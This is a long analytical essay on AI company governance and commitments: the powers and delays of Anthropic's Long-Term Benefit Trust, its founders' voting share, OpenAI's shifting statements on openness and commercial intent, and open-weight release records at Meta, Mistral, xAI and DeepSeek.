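The trust has no veto over what Anthropic does. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, and the trust can then act through the directors it has elected. The notice period before a sale of shares carrying half the votes, for example, was five days.

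### When the trust used its powers

Anthropic said the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Time or fundraising would trigger each step, and the trust would have a majority "within 4 years." Stein-Perlman, who had obtained the company's certificates from Delaware, worked out the dates in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A reader of the LessWrong copy quoted the rule for the last step, which would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised money so fast that the last step came due in November 2024, two and a half years early.

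The trustees were much slower to fill the seats than Anthropic was to provide them.

| Seats the trust could fill | From | Director who brought it to that number | Joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | September 2023 (planned) | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | 10 months |
| A majority | November 2024 | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | 17 months |

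Kreps runs the data company Confluent, Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis. The count also includes Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, who joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but the LessWrong user loops (2026) concluded by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had. By then the board had grown to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill.

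Anthropic did well on its public forecast. It promised the trust a majority of the board within four years, and the trust elected one in less than three. But that majority ended after only 38 days, when Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi). Under the certificate that Anthropic amended that September, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the other three until someone filled the empty seat. It was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October.

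The trustees largely caused the delays, and the trust was itself short of members. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Christiano left the following April. The trust did not replace either promptly. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had also left the trust by then, nine months after Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment.

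Shah's colleagues by then were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust is intended to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Christiano had spent his career on that subject, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees who are not specialists will depend more on the company to tell them when a model is dangerous. They don't need to be researchers to pick capable directors, though, and Bernanke has more experience of making decisions in a crisis than almost anyone.

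### How shareholders could overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it called the design an experiment and included what it called a failsafe. Shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. Anthropic did not say how large, and in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman objected that without the numbers, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

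The certificates he later obtained contained numbers, and they rose over time, as Anthropic had said they would.

| Period | What it took to change the trust's terms in the certificate |
|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | 75% of all votes, or a majority of each of three groups: the founders' voting shares, the first-round investors' shares and later investors' voting shares |
| From November 2025 | 85% of all votes, or 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the first-round shares and 75% of later investors' voting shares |

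Both calculations excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting shares. Under the group method, the founders could always block a change. Investors could act without the founders only by reaching 75% or 85% of all votes, which was impossible if the founders held more than 25% or 15%, respectively. Stein-Perlman could not work out how much the founders held.

He also read the certificate as requiring the consent of 75% of the board, or four of five directors. Once the trust had elected three, shareholders would have needed to persuade at least two of them. This would have been strong protection, but it applied to the certificate and not necessarily to the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. Another clause seemed to forbid weakening the trust at all while its shares existed, and Stein-Perlman could not reconcile the two.

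By October 2026 the amended certificate had no clause that let shareholders override the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

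People who have studied the failsafe disagree about whether it is a flaw. Stein-Perlman worried that investors would use it to get rid of the trust when safety became expensive. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter consider it the best feature of the design. They argue that guardians whom nobody can remove may seriously harm investors and the mission they guard, and they cite OpenAI's 2023 board as an example. Because Anthropic's trustees know that investors could remove them, Fried expects them to push the company but stop before they go too far.

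The disagreement is about which mistake is more likely. Fried's argument is persuasive if the trustees are reckless. But Anthropic created the trust for cases where doing the right thing would lose investors money, and trustees who back off whenever investors object are not much use then. A high threshold is a reasonable compromise, since 85% of shareholders are unlikely to agree on anything short of a real emergency. How reasonable it is depends on who holds the votes, and the public offering changed who holds them.

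### The founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. Class T belongs to the trust, Class E to employees other than the founders, and Class F to the seven founders.

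Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders would therefore win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them. Issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage.

A company called Founder LLC holds the share, and a majority of its seven members decides how to vote it. The Amodeis therefore need at least two of the other five to vote with them. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A votes. That should rarely happen, because seven yes-or-no votes produce a majority unless someone abstains.

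Anthropic's seven founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together the seven own about 10%. Each can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. If all seven did so, they would hold a majority of the general votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

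One reason for such an arrangement is that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and with ordinary shares they would have lost votes with every gift. It also spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's offering left it with one. The arrangement begins to end when fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date. Once Class F is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

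Still, the 2023 announcement did not hint at a founders' share. It said Anthropic had created a board seat for the investors in its third and later funding rounds, so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". That was Razavi's seat. Since the offering, the founders' share has decided the election of every director whom the trust does not choose, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own. Private investors often lose special rights when a company goes public, and these investors presumably agreed to it. But the announcement's forecast of who would control Anthropic, though right about the trust, was wrong that investors would keep a seat.

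The founders' voting share also affects the failsafe. If a supermajority of all votes can still override the trust, and Class F votes count toward it, outside investors can no longer override the trust by themselves, since they have at most 49.9% of the votes. To reach 85%, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. In June, Fried and Reiter described the failsafe as a power that investors held over the trust. Under these conditions, investors could use it after the offering only with the founders' agreement.

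### What would happen in a conflict

Of the three, only DeepMind is known to have had a serious conflict over control, which its owner won. xAI gave up its benefit status without a public dispute. Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed management or removed a director. Fried told Gioino that if the structure works for 10 or 15 years, someone might copy it. Sutskever, who had taken part in OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman, founded SSI without a similar body.

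If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid it, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they could ask the directors they had elected to stop the release, and replace any who refused. Four of the seven directors are enough to overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

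But the trust fully controls only three of those four seats. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust wants to elect that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq allows this because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from its usual independence rules.

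The founders elect three directors and the trust can freely choose three, so the designated director could decide a dispute between them. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is a weakness, because the structure's main promise was that the trust would choose a majority. Anthropic's structure does have an advantage over OpenAI's in 2023, whose designers didn't plan for what employees might do. Anthropic's employees formally vote on one seat, so a trust with a good case could try to win them over before anyone threatened to resign. But it would be asking them to side against the people who run the company, and at OpenAI more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive.

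Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. He had not seen any explicit rule that the decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board. The trustees' speed is also a concern, because a company can release a model within days of finishing its tests, while the trust has taken 8 to 17 months to fill each new seat it was given.

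## Openness

OpenAI's founders put "open" in its name, and Musk sued partly because he thought OpenAI had abandoned openness. But people use "open" to mean at least four different things, and a laboratory can offer one without the others.

### Four kinds of openness

A laboratory can publish research on how it built a model, and it can release the code for training or using the model. It can also release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone run the model on their own computers, alter it and remove its safeguards. It can share the benefits too, for example by making the model free to use or giving away the profits.

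xAI has released weights without code and code without weights. In August 2025 it published the weights of an older model, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no training code and no information about the data. In July 2026 xAI released all the code for Grok Build, a programming tool, which did not give anyone the model behind it. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, noted that this came a day after users found that the tool could upload entire folders to xAI's servers. One of them had watched it upload his passwords and private documents.

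Laboratories that release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium showed that full openness is possible by releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

### What OpenAI's founders said in 2015 and 2016

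In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It did not mention model weights.

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, having published everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit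 from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI quoted the exchange in its March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. It ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment but reproduced the full email at the end of the post.

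In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Brockman's answer included the same condition as Sutskever's email from less than three months earlier, but did not mention recruitment.

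OpenAI applied for its tax exemption on September 1, 2016, according to the registration form it filed in California. It told the Internal Revenue Service that it would "regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software under open-source licenses. The passages that the Associated Press quoted contain no exception for dangerous technology. OpenAI also wrote that it intended to make its research available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". That phrase appears in the tax regulations on scientific charities, so a lawyer may have chosen it. OpenAI could release results "regularly" and still withhold some, but a tax official who read those sentences would have expected more openness than Sutskever did eight months earlier.

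OpenAI made its firmest public statement on openness on an "About" page from around 2017. It committed itself in the words, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It also forecast that in the long term it would create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns".

OpenAI told a magazine and wrote on its website that it might become less open. It did not say publicly that openness was partly a way to recruit. A researcher who took lower pay in order to publish freely would have wanted to know that OpenAI's chief scientist saw publishing as useful for hiring people like them, and expected OpenAI to publish less over time.

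Brockman's draft for *Wired* also said that "in all cases" OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", a much bolder claim that has attracted less attention. He attached a condition to sharing research but none to sharing its benefits, and the claim about benefits has proved less accurate. Hundreds of millions of people were using the free version of ChatGPT by March 2024, but OpenAI charges for its best products, and investors and employees own most of the company.

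### The Charter's forecast

OpenAI made its clearest forecast about openness in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it then published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

A founding-era forecast that OpenAI would publish less came true. In 2020, OpenAI described the design of GPT-3, a language model, in a research paper. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld GPT-4's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI had put together the data.

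OpenAI's forecast that it would publish less was easy to get right, because it gave no date or amount and OpenAI could make it true by its own choice. OpenAI still deserves some credit for making the forecast, because it was bad for recruiting, and a laboratory that wanted only to attract researchers would have promised to keep publishing.

The part about safety research is harder to score, because something can become more important without becoming more common. OpenAI has since started a blog for its alignment researchers. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced it as a place for "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". The blog is some evidence for the forecast, though this description also implies that OpenAI had been leaving useful safety work unpublished.

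In its Charter, OpenAI forecast both an outcome and its cause, and the outcome could have happened for a different reason.

### Why OpenAI withheld its models

A laboratory that withholds a model because it is dangerous should be willing to release it once the danger proves small or equally capable models are free to download. A laboratory protecting its revenue would keep the model closed as long as customers paid for it or rivals could learn from it.

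OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits the safety explanation well. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2. Cornell researchers had also found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's articles were credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

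OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November anyway. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* came with a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, which OpenAI did not consider accurate enough to use alone. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had gone ahead because it had not seen significant misuse. Several replications also existed, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little. OpenAI had no product to protect in 2019, so there is little reason to doubt that safety was its main motive for withholding the model at first.

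OpenAI had mixed motives for not releasing GPT-3 openly. In June 2020 it began selling access through an API, which lets customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back without having the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) wrote that selling access would help pay for its research, that few organizations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the API. It also reviewed each customer's application before launch, which would have been impossible if anyone could download GPT-3. OpenAI mentioned money before misuse, which may not mean much, but it was open about the commercial reason and quoted it again in its 2024 comment.

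When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for withholding details about the model. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He gave a similar explanation for not disclosing the training data, which he regarded as technology.

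So the Charter's forecast about publishing was right, but OpenAI's chief scientist did not think safety was the main cause in the most important case up to that time. GPT-4 is also hard to reconcile with the commitment on the "About" page. Although OpenAI could reply that competing successfully paid for its mission and that the nonprofit would receive any profit above the investors' ceilings, investors would still benefit privately from the profit below them.

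Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. In 2016, however, he had written that openness was right for the time being and would become wrong later. By that reasoning, OpenAI had been right to share its research at first and had since reached the later stage. He may have meant that OpenAI's public position had been wrong, or he may have forgotten that he had correctly forecast the change.

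Competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. Within two weeks Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) introduced them to developers. OpenAI has kept its best models closed, and in the fall of 2026 it was still listing new models such as GPT-6.1 Sol with API prices.

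### Meta, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI might be a special case, since it began as a charity and became a business. Four other developers made statements about openness between 2023 and 2025. Meta was 20 years old by then, so its statements don't date from its founding era, but they are a useful comparison.

| Developer | Statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open release is the best way forward for AI (2024) | One large model open, its best model closed |
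| Mistral | It would bring open models to the frontier (2023) | Newest large model announced, weights not out in mid-October |
| xAI | Grok 3 would be open in about six months (August 2025) | Grok 3 not out by July |
| DeepSeek | It would not become closed (2024) | Still releasing weights |

In a July 2024 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release would make AI safer and keep a few companies from controlling it. He also said Meta gave up little by releasing its models because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He made the case again in August 2026, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported his warning about what would happen if only a few people or companies controlled superintelligence.

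Meta was less forthcoming about its stronger models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October Meta announced Muse Wonder, a closed model that was nearly as good as the best in the world. A few days later it released Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called this the strongest American open model by some distance, and said it was probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

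Muse Spark Open is also less open than its name suggests. According to Lambert, a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate license to use it in products. Products built on it must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's acceptable use rules. Lambert expects many people to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. All of this is consistent with Zuckerberg's claim that AI should be widely distributed, since he did not promise to release every model. But anyone who expected in 2024 that Meta would keep giving away its best work had been proved wrong by late 2026.

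Mistral, a French laboratory founded in 2023, has alternated between open and closed models. It let anyone download its first models, but in February 2024 it kept its flagship, Mistral Large, closed and sold access to it. In October 2026 Lambert reported that Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but had not yet released the weights.

Musk's statement is the easiest of these to score because he gave a date. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, he said that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, which also noted that the license restricted commercial uses. In February 2026, someone asked Musk whether xAI would still open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this as fulfilling his pledge, although xAI had not released the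 model. It still had not done so by July, almost eleven months after his forecast, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That page summarizes a Reddit discussion, so it is weak evidence, but users could easily check whether the model had been released. Musk had spent much of that time in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning open source. xAI did not owe openness to any donors, but Musk controlled the release and could have met his own date.

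DeepSeek has the best record of the four. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that it would not become closed. He argued that secrecy could not stop others from catching up for long, and that openness helped a company attract talented people. The second point is similar to Sutskever's recruiting argument, but Liang made it in public. Two years later DeepSeek was still releasing weights. In August 2026 it overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and Mozilla reports that no open model had led there before. DeepSeek also raised its prices that month. Most customers would rather pay someone to run a large model than buy the hardware, so a developer can give away weights and still charge for running the model.

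### Safety and commercial interest

OpenAI has a serious argument that closing its best models was right. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back or see how they are used. OpenAI's 2024 comment gives the example of hackers backed by several governments who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI, working with Microsoft, found them and shut them out. If it had released the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

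The argument for less openness has become stronger as models have improved. In September 2026 OpenAI for the first time gave a model, Astra, its highest risk rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with suitable tools and access the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, largely on its own. Anyone who could download Astra could remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals or power companies. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Astra is roughly the kind of system he was worried about.

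But a good safety reason for closure in 2026 may not have been OpenAI's reason in 2023. Closure also kept customers paying and made it harder for competitors to copy OpenAI's methods. It may also have helped with lawsuits, since outsiders who cannot see the training data will find it harder to prove that it contained their work. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that GPT-4's data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

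On September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's ranking were closed and the next four were open. Commercial interest and concern for safety would both produce roughly this pattern, so it doesn't show which matters more to developers. Leading developers have the most revenue to protect, while those behind can use openness to win users and staff. The strongest models are also the most dangerous, which gives developers a safety reason to keep them closed.

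Older models are a better test of whether companies withhold models for safety, because an old model adds little danger once people can freely download a more capable one. Yet xAI was still withholding Grok 3's weights in 2026, when far stronger models were free to download, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights even when it released the much more capable gpt-oss. Safety cannot explain either decision. The reason might be commercial secrecy, or it might be indifference, since preparing an old model for release takes work and few people want one.

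Keeping a model closed also delays the spread of its abilities for only a limited time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach the level of closed ones in a little over four months. OpenAI itself wrote in 2024 that the abilities of the best models would eventually spread widely, and suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could improve their defenses. A few months are useful for that purpose, but help much less against a danger that defenders cannot fix in that time.

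Sutskever forecast in 2023 that "in a few years" it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but by late 2026 that was still not obvious to everyone. Meta had just returned to releasing large models, and Mozilla reported that officials in Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Sutskever's 2016 forecast of what OpenAI would do was much more accurate.

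Jess Whittlestone, who headed AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for sharing less about GPT-4, but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. OpenAI had partly conceded this in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, where it said it planned to show further details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Outsiders who had seen those details could have judged whether each was dangerous or merely valuable to competitors.

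## Commercial intent

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, which made it much easier to charge for access to the model. Less than four years earlier, it had told the US tax authority that it did not plan to develop commercial products.

An organization may start selling products, depending on the revenue, and distributing profits to owners at different times, although people often describe the change from charity to business as one step. A museum with a gift shop sells products but would survive if the shop closed. A nonprofit hospital depends on patients' fees but has no owners. A startup can have owners for years before it has anything to sell.

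| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave investors a claim on future profits | March 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| First sold a product | June 2020 | March 2023 | Not yet |
| Came to depend on revenue | Gradually, after 2022 | By 2026 | Not yet |
| Paid profits to owners | Not known to have done so | Not known to have done so | Not known to have done so |
| Listed its shares | Planned for 2027 | November 2026 | No known plan |

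OpenAI's investors had a claim on its future profits 15 months before it sold anything. This gave OpenAI's leaders a reason to look for a product, so creating the for-profit company may have been a bigger commercial step than releasing ChatGPT.

### The 2016 tax application

Besides ruling out "commercial products or equipment", OpenAI wrote on its application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations. It also said it intended to "retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI was free to change these intentions as long as it reported the changes.

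OpenAI began reconsidering them within 11 months of applying. On July 20, 2017, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of upcoming work that included "Designing the for-profit structure" and "Negotiate merger terms with Cerebras", the chipmaker. A merger would have put OpenAI in the business of developing commercial equipment. It never happened, and the talks about a for-profit company broke down that September.

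The founders then considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Zilis described it as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". They had dropped the idea by March 2018, when Altman was working on an investment for four or five large companies. Their returns would have been capped at 50 times what they put in, and would have depended on OpenAI reaching "some semblance of money-making AGI". Zilis wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", so they may have cared more about seeing the technology early than about returns.

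OpenAI gave up two of its 2016 intentions when it created the capped-profit company in March 2019. The company was a partnership between the charity and private investors, which is a joint venture by most definitions, and it took over nearly all of the charity's intellectual property. OpenAI kept to a third intention, not to develop commercial products, for another year.

Nothing in the published emails suggests that the founders were secretly planning a product when they applied. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in 2015, but he was discussing how to pay researchers, not what to sell. The founders' case for a for-profit company came from the cost of computing, which they did not take seriously until 2017. The application therefore seems to have been sincere, though the plan later changed.

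OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the mission had not changed, and that OpenAI now believed the best way to accomplish it was to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. That is a reason for changing the 2016 plan, but it does not make the plan a more accurate forecast of what OpenAI would do.

### The 2019 post and its draft

On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the post announcing the capped-profit company. In the draft, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, but added in parentheses that it was "open to non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim".

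OpenAI published the post five days later without the exception for licensing. It had also replaced "how to make money" with "how to create a return".

The missing exception turned out to be the most accurate part. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes Brockman as saying that the "point of licensing some of our technologies" was to pay for building AGI. OpenAI's leaders already had some reason to expect such a deal in March, when Altman told Musk in the same email that they were discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

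It is unclear why OpenAI removed the exception. Someone may have cut it just to shorten the sentence. OpenAI could also argue that "a return" means payments to investors, not income from licensing technology to fund research. But few readers would have drawn that distinction. A researcher deciding in March 2019 whether to join OpenAI would have read that it might earn nothing until it had built AGI, while Musk, who had left the board, had read that licensing might come sooner. As with the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI's private statement was more accurate than its public one.

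Altman's email also said that investors "should never expect a profit", a remark Musk later complained about in court. But the draft in the same email said that investors could get a "fixed return if we succeed at our mission". Together, the two statements amount to a warning that investors would probably lose their money but might make a great deal. That was a reasonable warning for a company with no product, but it was far too pessimistic as a forecast, because the early investors' stakes later became extremely valuable, at least on paper.

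### OpenAI's products

OpenAI made its first sales in June 2020, when it began charging for access to GPT-3 through its API. It released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022, and started selling a subscription in February 2023.

In his January 2018 email to Musk, Karpathy warned that building "a product from scratch would steal focus from AI research" and take a long time. He pictured a product as separate from the research. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a language model from its research to hold a conversation, and the model needed little else to attract users.

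OpenAI's founders forecast chatbots fairly well. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that there should be "convincing chatbots" within three years, and Altman hoped in December 2018 that OpenAI would have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. OpenAI described its future product on its 2016 tax form, without expecting to sell it.

OpenAI came to depend on revenue gradually. Before ChatGPT, investors paid for nearly everything. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that by the end of November 2026, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion and expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in that year. Annualized revenue is usually the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year, though OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

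Sales therefore pay for roughly half of what OpenAI spends. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover the current shortfall for almost three years. If all its customers left and it kept spending at the same rate, the money would last less than a year and a half. OpenAI could cut its spending, but it would have to give up much of its planned research, which is good evidence that it now depends on revenue.

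### Advertising

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI (The Business Index, *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Within 200 days they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annual rate at $3 billion after a jump on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That rate may fall after the shopping season.

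Altman's remark came too late to be a founding-era statement, and he did not promise that ChatGPT would stay free of ads. A company may also turn to a last resort once its other options have failed, and OpenAI could say that subscriptions and sales to businesses did not cover its costs. But it now describes advertising as "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and its API, which suggests a regular source of revenue rather than a last resort.

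Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. Even at $3 billion a year, they would make up about 6% of its revenue and cover about 7% of its 2026 cash shortfall.

OpenAI justifies ads mainly by saying that they help pay for the free version of ChatGPT. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and many of them could not afford a subscription. This is a good reason, and it fits Brockman's 2016 claim that OpenAI would give the benefits of its research to the world. But OpenAI attracts advertisers by telling them that people come to ChatGPT while choosing business software or planning a renovation, which is also when users most need advice from someone with nothing to sell.

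### OpenAI's delayed listing

In September 2026, three months after OpenAI submitted its draft listing papers, Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said he was "happy" to do the necessary safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

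OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Ma noted that in June it was already leaning toward 2027, when its leaders were mainly concerned about SpaceX, whose shares had tumbled after listing. Markets were still unsettled in September. By December, OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below its internal target. The company was also struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, even after lowering its price. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the most recent quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

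Altman may well have meant what he said about safety. But the delay also suited OpenAI financially, so it is weak evidence that the company would put safety first when doing so would hurt it financially.

### Anthropic

Anthropic had investors from the beginning, and its founders never said it would have no products. When it announced its first $124 million in funding in May 2021, Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the near term. The company wrote on its website that it saw commercial opportunities later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about two years after its founding.

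This forecast was accurate but easy to make. The founders gave no date or amount, and most of them were still working at OpenAI when it started selling GPT-3. They do deserve credit for telling early recruits that the company would probably become a business.

Anthropic's revenue then grew from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*. Over those nine months, the company took in $33.2 billion and had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so customers paid for about 96% of its operating costs. Blodget also estimated monthly revenue and concluded that it had barely grown between July and September.

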